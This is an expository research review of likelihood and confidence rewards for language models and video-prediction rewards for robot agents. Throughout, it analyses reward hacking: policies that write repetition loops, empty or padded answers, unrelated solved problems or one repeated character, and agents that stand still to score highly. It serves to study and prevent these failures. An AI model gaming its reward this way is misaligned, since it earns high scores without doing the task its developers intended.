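The loop scores −37.4 nats in total, or −0.19 per token. At the measured rate, 200 tokens of human prose score −503, or −2.52 per token. The model gives the loop a probability about 10^202 times higher than the prose. About two thirds of the loop's negative score comes from its first copy, and the last fifteen copies together lower it by only 1.5 nats.

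The content of the repeated sentence hardly matters. Even if the first copy consists of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with a penalty of 108 nats, the loop still scores higher than the prose as long as the other 190 tokens have an average probability above roughly one in eight.

An empty answer can score higher than both, as in the earlier example, where it scored −6.9. The total score therefore favours the empty answer, while the loop scores highest at a fixed length or when the score is averaged per token.

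### Objective, data and copying circuits

Language models give repeated sentences a very high probability even when such repeats are rare in their training data, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is the training objective, which raises the probability of real text one token at a time. Holtzman and colleagues argue that a model trained this way doesn't model the text as a whole, and so can't capture people's habit of avoiding the obvious.

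Experiments with other objectives give this some support. In a method called DITTO, Xu and colleagues made artificial training texts by repeating a sentence many times, and trained their model to give the tokens in each copy half the probability they had in the previous one. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model also became slightly better at predicting real text. Two older methods, which lower the probability of words already used, also reduced repetition, but the probability of a repeated sentence still rose with each copy, whereas after DITTO it fell. This shows that a different objective can remove the effect, but not that the usual objective causes it. Some repetition also remained after DITTO, with duplicates making up 22% of four-word phrases in the greedy text, compared with 1.1% in human text.

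Another explanation is that the training data is itself repetitive. Vera Zúñiga (2026) reviews the evidence for it in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues (2023) sorted five datasets by how repetitive they were and trained copies of GPT-2 on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. To test whether the repetition was the cause, they also dropped the model's attention to repeated words during training. They concluded that several rival explanations, including the training objective, can be reduced to whether training penalises repetition in the data.

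A third group of researchers looks inside the trained network. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which copy earlier text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. This is useful in ordinary text, where names and set phrases recur, but in a loop every token has an earlier match to copy. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which induction heads come to dominate the other heads' influence on the output, so the entropy of the next token falls sharply. Certain neurons later in the network then amplify the copying signal.

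Copying only partly explains repetition, according to Mahaut and Franzon (2025) in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 human sentences, and 82% of the continuations fell into a cycle under greedy decoding. They then produced the same cycles by putting two copies of the repeated phrase in the prompt. The outputs were identical, but the model computed them differently. When the loop arose naturally, its tokens had a high probability from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. When the prompt supplied the copies, the probability started low and rose steeply, and some heads counteracted the loop.

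Two heads were involved in both cases. In the natural loops, they became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the phrase, which gave them a pattern to copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins for other reasons and that copying then contributes to it. If they are right, disabling the copying heads would weaken a loop but might not prevent it.

Vera Zúñiga tried to separate the effects of training data and network by comparing models trained on the same data. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds its most probable next token, drops the oldest and repeats, counting how often the sequence settles permanently on one token. Pythia-160M's sequences settled from 43% of starting points, compared with only 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size and general design trained on the same corpus. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the same line-break token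 as the Pythia models, at least as often as most of those models did, but they did not stay on it. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determine which token a sequence reaches and the network determines whether it stays there.

This is suggestive, but a two-token window gives the model almost nothing to copy, and Vera Zúñiga notes that nine more tokens of context can change the result. The comparison also can't overturn an experiment like the one by Li and colleagues, which changed the training data directly.

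The three explanations are more compatible than the dispute implies. Real text contains enough repetition for copying to improve predictions, the objective rewards anything that improves predictions, and the network develops induction heads, which copy. Vera Zúñiga cites work in which the amount of repetition in the data determines whether these heads form. In a loop, unlike in useful copying, each copy supplies more evidence for the next, and ordinary training contains few examples that would teach the model to stop.

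### Getting into a loop and getting out

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. They generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found where each loop began, and replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates. This reduced the share of repetitive texts from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under nucleus sampling, so changing two tokens at the start of a loop is often enough to prevent it. Removing parts of the network to save memory made repetition more common, and more than 60% of greedy texts became repetitive even after further training.

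After enough repetitions, escaping the loop can become impossible. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, samples only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.9. Chen and Wang prove that a position in a loop locks exactly when the probability of the loop's next token reaches the threshold, because the rule then discards every other token. With a threshold of 0.9, the loop in the worked example locks from the fourth copy onwards. In their eleven models, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages stayed locked to the end of the test.

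A model that samples from all the tokens can always escape a loop, but the chance of escape can be too small to matter. With no threshold and a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens, Qwen3-4B still looped until it ran out of space in 53 of 360 texts, compared with 59 under its usual settings.

### What decoding rules leave unchanged

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy, and in their experiment it brought both perplexity and the frequency of loops close to those of human text. It also removes the many improbable tokens that make text from unrestricted sampling incoherent. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for this by proving that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could occur in real text.

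Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that the text already contains. Chen and Wang show that the result depends on whether the penalty keeps growing. Subtracting a fixed 2 from the logit raises the probability at which a loop locks from 0.9 to 0.985, but a long enough loop will often exceed that threshold too. A penalty that grows with every copy eventually ends the loop.

A popular penalty called DRY grows with the length of the passage the model is copying, but it restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks to protect formatting. Lists and data files contain so many of these that the penalty stays too small to break many loops. Chen and Wang added a term that grows with the number of copies. In 1,800 such texts from five models, the number of loops that ran to the length limit fell from 150 with DRY alone to zero with the added term.

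These penalties also suppress repetition that people want. DRY lowered scores on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because calculations often reuse the same expressions. When users asked for a passage to be repeated word for word several times, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%.

All of these rules act after the model has computed its logits, so they change the distribution of the generated text, q, but not the model's own distribution, p. A likelihood reward uses p, so the loop in the worked example still scores −37 nats and the prose −503 under any sampling rule. A penalty may keep a text generator out of the loop, but a policy trained on the raw score still has as much to gain from finding it. The designer could subtract the same penalty from the reward, but the reward would then no longer be the log-likelihood, and it would also penalize the useful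 repetition that DRY suppresses.

Retraining the model does change the score. DITTO directly trains the model to give repeated sentences a lower probability. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) retrained models that transcribe scanned documents. They showed the models pairs of outputs, with a looping one as the example to avoid, and cut the rate of loops by up to 87.6%. Their two finished models looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of documents. Even rare loops are expensive for a company running such a model, because each continues to the length limit and one can nearly double the computing time for a batch of requests.

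### How current models fare

Recent open models seldom loop in ordinary prose when run with the settings their developers recommend. Chen and Wang found loops in none of the prose texts from Qwen3-4B and in 7% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. In lists, tables and data files, the two models looped in 21% and 16% of texts respectively, and the rates for three other models ranged from 1% to 34%. Larger models seem to loop less. On a mixed set of prompts, Qwen3.6-35B looped in 4.5% of texts and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 15.6%. Chen and Wang did not test the largest commercial models, which may loop even less.

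A model that rarely loops in its own writing can still give loops a high score. Gemma-2-9B looped least of the five models on lists and data files, in only 4 of 360 texts. Yet after 200 copies of a sentence, it gave a typical token of the next copy odds of about 65 million to 1 in favor, so as a reward model it would give loops a very high reward.

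## Training language models on likelihood or confidence

Searching for text with a high likelihood or confidence score leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an engineer who gets bad results can switch to another decoding rule. Training on the score changes the weights until the model produces high-scoring text without a search.

In this section, the language model is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. A small penalty discourages the policy from drifting from the initial model.

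Likelihood can enter the score in three ways. The score can rise with the probability that a frozen model assigns to the policy's text, with the policy's own confidence in its text, or with how probable the policy's reasoning makes a reference answer supplied by the engineer.

### A frozen scorer

This is the likelihood reward of the earlier sections, which favours very short answers as a total and padding or loops as an average.

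*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Levine and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related design. Its score, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token distribution p is from the uniform distribution U over the vocabulary, using KL(U‖p) averaged over the tokens of the answer. A frozen copy of the initial model computed the score while the policy was trained on mathematics problems.

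Around the hundredth update, the policy began to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. This raised its score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When Zhao and colleagues let the scorer change along with the policy, this exploit didn't appear. This is surprising because a scorer that changes with the policy provides no fixed standard.

### The policy's own confidence

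Suppose the reward is the log-likelihood that the policy assigns to its own text. As with the refitted model in the first section, only the entropy term remains, so the average reward is −H(q). A policy that always answers a question with the same text gets the maximum reward of zero, whether that text is a correct proof, a wrong number or one repeated character.

The penalty for drifting helps less than one might expect. If p₀ is the initial model and β the weight of the penalty, the policy maximises

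−H(q) − β KL(q‖p₀) = −(1 − β) H(q) + β E_q[ln p₀]

For any β between 0 and 1, both terms on the right are highest when the policy always writes the initial model's most probable text, which may be empty or a loop. The studies below mostly set β at 0.001 or 0.005. If the initial model's answers have an entropy of 100 nats, the policy starts with a score of −100. With β at 0.005, a policy that always wrote the same 200 random tokens, each with a surprisal of 20 nats under the initial model, would score higher, at −0.005 × 4,000 = −20. The penalty can still slow the drift. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics solved 15.3% of problems on a coding test with β at 0.005, and 8.1% without the penalty.

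This objective does not depend on whether the answer is correct. It relies on the assumption, stated by Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and found that confidence near the end of a response correlated with accuracy much more strongly than confidence near the beginning. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone was a poor predictor of accuracy.

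Researchers measure confidence by log-likelihood, by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, or by self-certainty. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves under simplifying assumptions that training on any of these lowers the policy's entropy. However, the measures can rank models differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17 nats and a self-certainty of 2.1. A model that is evenly split between two tokens and gives the other two a probability of one in a million each has a higher entropy, 0.69, but also a higher self-certainty, 5.9. Self-certainty mostly rewards giving some tokens very low probabilities, so a policy can score well while still splitting most of its probability between a few others.

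### The gains of 2025

These rewards worked surprisingly well at first. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the accuracy of the same model trained with GRPO on correct answers, where the study made that comparison.

| Study | Reward | Model | Test | Before | After | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five mathematics tests | 24.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
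| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 (competition problems) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.3 | – |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 (30 hard problems) | 11.0 | 27.0 | – |

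Agarwal and colleagues used 35,000 mathematics questions without their answers. They stopped each reinforcement-learning run early using a validation set, so their figures don't show what longer training would have done. Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, so the improvement in coding is more striking than the one in mathematics. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports a similar gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics tests, with a reward that measures uncertainty over the meaning of answers instead of their wording.

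Prabhudesai and colleagues tested six models that had already been tuned to follow instructions. For most tests, they trained the models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school word problems, for which they used separate training questions. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B improved from 38.1% to 49.2%, but the other five models gained at most 1.1 percentage points, partly because most of them already scored above 85%.

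The gains also depend on the model and the task. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to lower its token entropy, its score on MATH500 rose from 40.6% to 41.0%, while training on correct answers raised it to 52.0%. On another mathematics test, the entropy reward lowered the score from 22.4% to 19.1%. The reward barely changed a Qwen model's score on a test of predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, where a model's confidence is a poor guide to the right answer.

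### When the gains turn into losses

Zhang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with each of the three confidence measures. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Some runs broke down, and their responses suddenly became shorter. Only Qwen2.5-Math, which had seen far more mathematics in earlier training, kept improving.

They also sorted the answers of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 by whether each was right and whether it was in the requested format.

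| Updates | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

(Zhang and colleagues swap the last two totals, printing 235 right and 261 wrong, but their breakdown adds up to the figures here.) On a test that requires the correct format, the model would score 28 answers higher after 20 updates. All of that gain came from formatting, since the number of right answers regardless of format had fallen by two. By the fortieth update the model had lost another 28 right answers, and its score on that test was back where it began.

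The results of Zhao and colleagues show a milder version of this pattern. After ten updates, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, both mathematics benchmarks. Its scores then leveled off slightly below this early peak, at 79.2% and 61.2% by the end of training. Over the same period, the same model trained on correct answers rose from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on MATH500.

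Other confidence rewards did much worse in their hands:

| Reward | Model | What the policy came to write |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | Qwen2.5-3B | Shorter and shorter answers |
| Average log-likelihood per token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Overly long answers |
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | The same character, whatever the question |
| Low token entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Longer, less accurate answers after an early peak |
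| Self-certainty, with the settings for small models | Qwen2.5-7B | A solution, followed by work on an unrelated problem |

The first two rows match the arithmetic for totals and averages. The model that collapsed to a single character did so after only a few updates, and many of its responses were already repetitive before training. Training the same model on self-certainty sharply reduced its repetitive output. Zhao and colleagues prevented the 7-billion-parameter model's collapse by using a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question. A poor training set can also cause this problem. If the questions are incomplete, a model may become more confident in writing problem-like text of its own than in answering.

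Some degenerate text looks normal, and a filter for repeated phrases would not catch it. Zhang and colleagues counted words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a closer look at an earlier step. In Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.007 to 0.002 within 60 updates. The researchers interpret the drop as overconfidence, in which the model settles on its first idea and stops looking for alternatives.

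*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also describes models that improve early and then collapse, with different rewards failing in different ways. It reports that small datasets prevent the collapse, and it presents training on the test questions, as Prabhudesai and colleagues did, as a safe application. It finds that the step at which a model collapses predicts how much the model will gain from reinforcement learning, so researchers could compare models with little compute by deliberately training each one until it collapses.

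### Useful sharpening or the start of collapse?

The early gains may occur because training sharpens what the model already knew, making its better answers more frequent. They may also be the first stage of the collapse. A small example shows how both can be true.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 60% of the time, through 100 derivations with a probability of 0.006 each. It gives one wrong guess with a probability of 0.02. The remaining 38% is spread over 3,800 muddled answers with a probability of 0.0001 each. If the reward is the total log-likelihood, the idealised update rule in the proofs by Zhang and colleagues amounts to raising every probability to a power and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The power grows as training goes on.

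| Power | Correct derivations | Wrong guess | Muddled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| 2 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |

Training first raises accuracy by removing muddled answers. The same process then lowers accuracy because the wrong guess is more probable than any single correct derivation. Correct reasoning can take many forms, so its probability is divided among them. In Yoshida's argument, the empty string is more probable than any single good translation for the same reason.

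The sharpening half of this account has good support. Agarwal and colleagues also lowered a model's entropy while it generated text, without changing its weights, and this raised scores by about 3% on average. Gradually lowering the temperature worked about as well on mathematics, so some of the benefit requires no learning. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates, which is too little training to teach a model much mathematics. The test questions had been removed from the data its model learned from, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gains. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, looked inside models while studying repetition and flattery, and found that training on rewards mostly changes how much a model uses the mechanisms it already has.

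Formatting explains another part of the gains, and in the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B it explains all of them. To test for this, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct format alone. Averaged over their five tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the format reward and 57.7% with the entropy reward, so formatting could account for about a third of the improvement. The model also scored 52.8% when trained with a random reward. Across all models and tests, the entropy reward led to higher scores than the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons, but three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, the only test where the training questions were separate from the test questions.

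Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of at least 0.489 improved with training, while those at 0.436 or less gained little or nothing. This fits both explanations, since a model that already follows instructions has fewer formatting errors to fix and less uncertainty to remove.

Training a model to be less confident can also raise its benchmark scores, which makes it harder to credit confidence itself for the gains from rewarding it. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when training only increased its entropy. According to Agarwal and colleagues, that kind of training also collapses eventually. If rewarding either higher or lower confidence can raise scores for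 a while, an early rise is weak evidence that a reward measures good reasoning.

### Letting the policy vote on its target

The example above goes wrong because the reward treats every wording as a separate outcome. If the engineer groups texts by their final answer, the correct derivations form one group with a probability of 0.6, and sharpening favours that group at every stage. Rewards based on meaning or majority votes group texts in this way. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, each answer earned a reward if it matched the most common answer sampled for the same question. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.6% on MATH500, the same as when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers.

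But the policy's own answers still determine the target. If its most common answer is wrong, training makes that answer more common, and a policy that answered "7" to every question would receive the maximum reward. Grouping the answers also requires a way to tell when two of them agree, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays or programs.

### Fixing the target

A reference answer takes this choice away. The policy reads a question x and writes its reasoning z, and a model then computes the likelihood of the reference answer a*:

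r = ln p(a* | x, z)

Two methods from 2025, RLPR and VeriFree, use rewards of this general kind. The policy controls only z, so it can't raise its reward by choosing an easier text to be scored. In this made-up example, the question is 17 × 6 and the reference answer is 102.

| The policy's reasoning | Average log-likelihood of its own text | Log-likelihood of "102" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | −0.30 | −0.02 |
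| Equally fluent working that leads to 112 | −0.30 | −6.9 |
| A phrase repeated many times | −0.01 | −3.0 |
| None | – | −3.0 |

A confidence reward gives the loop the highest score and doesn't distinguish the correct working from the wrong one. Under the reference-answer reward, the scores of the two workings differ by almost seven nats, and the loop scores no higher than writing nothing.

This protection extends beyond the example. No stock phrase can make every answer likely at once, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to at most one. If the policy writes the same text for every question and the questions themselves don't help the scorer predict the answers, the average reward can't exceed the negative of the reference answers' entropy. That limit is −4.6 nats for 100 equally common answers, but −0.33 if nine answers in ten are "yes" and the rest are "no". In the second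 case, the policy can therefore earn a high reward by always arguing for "yes", which is a version of the dark-room problem.

Training on correct answers with GRPO gives full reward when an answer matches a fixed target and none otherwise. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, this training kept improving performance on mathematics, while training on self-certainty levelled off. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with correct answers gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. Adding the two signals together was worse than using correct answers alone. Briefly sharpening a model with self-certainty may therefore be useful if training switches to a fixed target before performance declines.

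A likelihood reward also gives partial credit, which affects how the policy handles doubt. Suppose the policy's best guess is right 30% of the time. If it argues firmly for that guess, the scorer gives the reference answer a probability of 0.98 when the guess is right and 0.001 when it is wrong, so the average log probability is −4.8 nats. If it instead lists ten candidates that include the right answer, and the scorer gives each a probability of 0.1, the log probability is −2.3 nats, so rewarding the log probability encourages hedging. Using the probability itself as the reward encourages bluffing, because the firm guess then averages 0.29 and the list gets 0.10.

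The reward also depends on the wording of the reference. A model that has correctly worked out that the answer is one half may give "0.5" a high probability and "1/2" a low one. With a reference of several hundred words, most of the log-likelihood reflects phrasing, and the policy may get more reward by imitating the style of the references than by solving the problem. Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the part of the score that they share, but an attempt that makes the reference's phrasing more likely still gets extra reward.

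If the policy and the scorer share weights, training on a limited set of questions can also lead the model to memorize the answers. "102" then becomes almost certain after any reasoning, so the score is close to its maximum whether the reasoning is careful or a loop. An engineer can detect this by replacing the reasoning with an unrelated passage and computing the likelihood again. If the likelihood hardly changes, the reward is no longer measuring the reasoning.

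## Video-prediction rewards and agents that stand still

With a fixed reference answer, the policy can't choose the text that the model scores. An agent trained on a video model has more freedom because its movements produce the frames, and it can nearly always stand still. VIPER, the method of Escontrela and colleagues, worked well on many tasks, and its developers also recorded where it led agents to stand still.

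### From frames to a reward

The method first compresses the video with a network called a VQ-GAN, which replaces each 64 × 64-pixel frame with a small grid of codes. Each code is one of 1,024 entries in a learned codebook and roughly describes one patch of the image. The grid is 8 × 8 for DeepMind Control, a set of tasks with simple simulated bodies. It is 16 × 16 for Atari games and for RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, because their images contain more detail.

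A second network, an autoregressive transformer like those in language models, then learns to predict the codes of expert videos. It goes through a frame row by row and gives a probability to each code, given the earlier codes in that frame and all the codes in the preceding frames. The log probabilities add up, as they do for the tokens of a sentence, and the sum serves as the log-likelihood of the frame. (Strictly, it is the log-likelihood of the codes. The exact figure for the image would require a sum over every possible combination of codes, which is impractical.)

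The engineer then freezes both networks and trains an agent with the reward

r = ln p(next frame | last k frames) + β × exploration bonus

The video models for Control and Atari process 16 frames at a time, and those for RLBench process four. An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and without it the agent's behaviour collapsed. Computing a likelihood is much faster than generating a video, so the reward slows training only slightly.

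### Results on 28 tasks

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 Control tasks, 7 Atari games and 6 RLBench tasks. For Control and Atari, they trained expert agents on the true task reward and kept videos of the best 50 or 100 out of 1,000 episodes per task. For RLBench, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene produced 100 demonstrations of each task. The agents trained with VIPER saw only pixels and received no task reward.

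On the Control tasks, VIPER agents came close to expert level. They did slightly worse than agents trained on the task reward, which also had access to the exact state of the simulation. On Atari they did nearly as well as agents trained on the task reward, and on RLBench they did better. The task reward in RLBench arrives only after a long series of correct actions, whereas the video model gives feedback at every step. VIPER also outperformed AMP, an adversarial imitation method. The results come from three training runs per task.

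The reward even worked for a robot and task that never appeared together in the videos. The researchers trained a video model on videos of one robot arm doing 23 tasks and another doing 30, with 20 tasks in common. Using the resulting reward, the second arm learned a task that only the first had demonstrated.

A likelihood reward therefore doesn't always lead to a dark room. The outcome may depend largely on whether the recordings contain stillness. An expert runner never stops, so a model trained on recordings of one assigns a low likelihood to a runner frozen in mid-stride. But if a robot arm starts each demonstration at rest, the model is trained on many examples in which nothing happens, and staying still can earn a high reward.

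The reward depends on the whole image, including parts that have little to do with skill. In the expert Pong videos used to train the video model, the opponent's score is always zero. When the opponent scored against a learning agent, the scoreboard showed a digit that never appeared there in those videos, and the agent's play became more erratic. Agents were generally more stable when the researchers masked the scoreboard.

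### When each frame resembles the last

The high likelihoods for a stationary robot arm, mentioned in the first section, came from the RLBench models. Agents trained on them rarely moved or interacted with the scene. Escontrela and colleagues suggest this was partly because the simulator updates the arm very often and the arm accelerates slowly at the start of a demonstration, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. They found it better to train the model on every fourth frame. They computed the reward the same way, predicting each frame from the frames four steps earlier, eight steps earlier and so on.

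A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the arm moves in notches, each just large enough to change the codes. In the demonstrations, it moves one notch in 30% of steps and stays still in the rest, and the steps are independent. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the following scores.

| Movement since the previous frame in the model's input | Probability, every frame | Score in nats | Probability, every fourth frame | Score in nats |
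|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| One notch | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.41 | −0.89 |
| Two notches | – | – | 0.26 | −1.33 |
| Three notches | – | – | 0.08 | −2.58 |

Changing the frame rate can reverse which behavior scores higher, even when the demonstrations are the same. At the full frame rate, no movement is the most probable outcome, and over a hundred steps a motionless arm scores −36 nats while an arm that moves one notch every four steps scores −57. With frames four steps apart, the motionless arm scores −143 and the moving one −89.

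Spacing helps only if the arm usually moves between sampled frames. If the demonstrations contain pauses of 40 steps, frames four steps apart will still look the same during a pause, and a model given several identical frames will predict another. Wider spacing would make stillness less probable but movement harder to predict. Escontrela and colleagues don't give success rates at the full frame rate, so it is unclear how much the change improved performance.

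### Too little context, or only one predicted future

The number of context frames, k, also affects how the reward treats stillness. Escontrela and colleagues expect stationary behaviour when k is zero. In that case, a frame of a runner in mid-stride gets the same score whether the runner is moving or frozen. One context frame gives the runner's position but not their speed or direction. In Escontrela and colleagues' experiments on Control, more context improved performance, with diminishing returns.

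Adding context takes a lot of computation when the frames are detailed. Sixteen frames of 64 codes make a sequence of 1,024 codes, and sixteen frames of 256 codes make 4,096. Using fewer codes saves computation but can remove small objects. Escontrela and colleagues found that models with too few codes failed to represent the ball in the Atari game Breakout. If the ball is missing from the codes, the reward can't depend on whether the paddle follows it.

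Stillness appeared in experiments with another kind of reward model, based on a method called BYOL. This model turns each frame into a list of numbers and predicts the lists for several future frames. The agent's penalty is the squared distance between these predictions and the list for the frame the agent observes. Agents trained this way often ended up in a stationary pose, which earned a high reward.

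The model is deterministic, so it predicts only one future even when several are plausible. It scales every list to length one, so the squared distance between two lists can range from 0 for identical directions to 4 for opposite ones. Suppose the next frame of a moving body has two equally likely outcomes whose lists are at right angles. The best single prediction is halfway between them, at a squared distance of 0.59 from each. The model can predict the next frame of a motionless body exactly, so there is no penalty. An observation at the halfway point would also avoid the penalty, even though it never occurs in the expert videos.

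The penalty also includes predictions made several steps earlier, and the BYOL model becomes inaccurate after a few steps. A body at rest keeps looking the same, so even long-range predictions are easy. Despite standing still, agents trained with BYOL scored higher than those trained with MaskGIT, which computes likelihoods but with more noise.

Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the reward can encourage agents to seek predictable states. An example with the codes shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a frame has 256 codes, of which 240 show a fixed background and have a probability of 0.999 each. The other 16 show a moving arm and have a probability of 0.3 each. The background contributes −0.24 nats and the arm −19.3, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the arm, which is what the task is about. If the arm stops and its codes become as predictable as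 the background, the frame's score rises from −19.5 to −0.26.

### A reward for predictability

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, deliberately reward low uncertainty. Their argument is that a video model trained on experts makes consistent predictions after frames that look like an expert's and varied predictions after unfamiliar ones. An agent that keeps the predictions consistent should therefore be behaving like an expert. Their learned reward is the negative of the model's entropy:

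−H(p) = E_p[ln p(next frame | last two frames)]

E_p is an average over frames that the model generates, so Diffusion Reward scores how certain the model was before the agent observed the next frame, whereas VIPER scores the observed frame itself. In Diffusion Reward, the observed frame affects the reward only later, once it is part of the history.

The video model is a diffusion model that turns random codes into a predicted frame in ten steps. Averaging over many such frames would be slow, so Huang and colleagues generate one frame for each step the agent takes and use a bound on its log-likelihood as the estimate. They then subtract the average for the expert videos and divide by the standard deviation.

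To support their argument, they measured how similar the generated frames were when the history came from an expert and when random actions replaced some or all of the expert's actions. In the table, SSIM measures similarity (1 for identical images) and LPIPS measures perceived difference (0 for identical images).

| Share of random actions | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (expert) | 0.941 | 0.0171 |
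| 25% | 0.901 | 0.0371 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.0421 |
| 75% | 0.844 | 0.0645 |
| 100% | 0.829 | 0.0597 |

The generated frames become more varied as the behaviour becomes more random, apart from a small reversal in the last row of the LPIPS column. Some of the difference may come from familiarity, because the model had seen these expert trajectories during training. The table also has no row for a robot that doesn't move at all, which is the case that matters most here, since a robot acting at random keeps moving. The next frame after two identical frames could be easier to predict than the next frame of an expert at work.

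### What keeps Diffusion Reward from paying for stillness

The agents don't receive the entropy term alone. The full reward is

r = (1 − α) × entropy term + α × novelty bonus + β × task reward

where the task reward is 1 when the simulator registers success and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set β to 1 for every task and α to 0.95 for all but one. The exception is turning a pen in a robot hand, where the novelty bonus could encourage the hand to drop the pen, so they set α to zero.

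With these weights, the entropy term has little influence on any one step. A motionless robot that scores two standard deviations above the expert average gains only 0.1 per step from this term, while a single step that earns the task reward adds 1. The novelty bonus shrinks as observations become familiar, so a motionless robot soon receives very little from it.

With this combined reward, Huang and colleagues report improvements over the best competing methods of 38% on seven gripper tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and 35% on three robot-hand tasks from the Adroit benchmark. The competing methods also received the task reward. VIPER did worse than the novelty bonus used with no learned reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that VIPER's log-likelihoods varied so much in size that they drowned out the bonus. Rescaling the log-likelihoods helped, but VIPER still did worse than Huang and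 colleagues' method. On two of the hand tasks, the entropy reward also worked better than log-likelihood with either kind of video model.

In experiments on those two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, performance fell sharply without the task reward. It fell less on the door task, where opening the door is itself novel and so earns the bonus. Performance also fell when α was much higher or lower than 0.95.

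The reward is also noisy because the diffusion model starts from random codes, so the same history can produce different rewards. When Huang and colleagues removed this randomness, performance got worse. Averaging over four generated frames instead of one made the reward steadier, but learning stalled for part of the training. They conclude that some noise helps the agent explore, but too much makes its exploration aimless.

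These results suggest that the added terms and the noise are much of the reason the robot stays active. They don't prove it, because Huang and colleagues measured success rather than movement, and an agent can fail to hammer a nail while moving constantly. The amount of context seems less important here than in VIPER. One or two frames were enough, and four or eight gave slightly worse results, possibly because the model overfitted to the expert trajectories. The two methods were tested on different tasks, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

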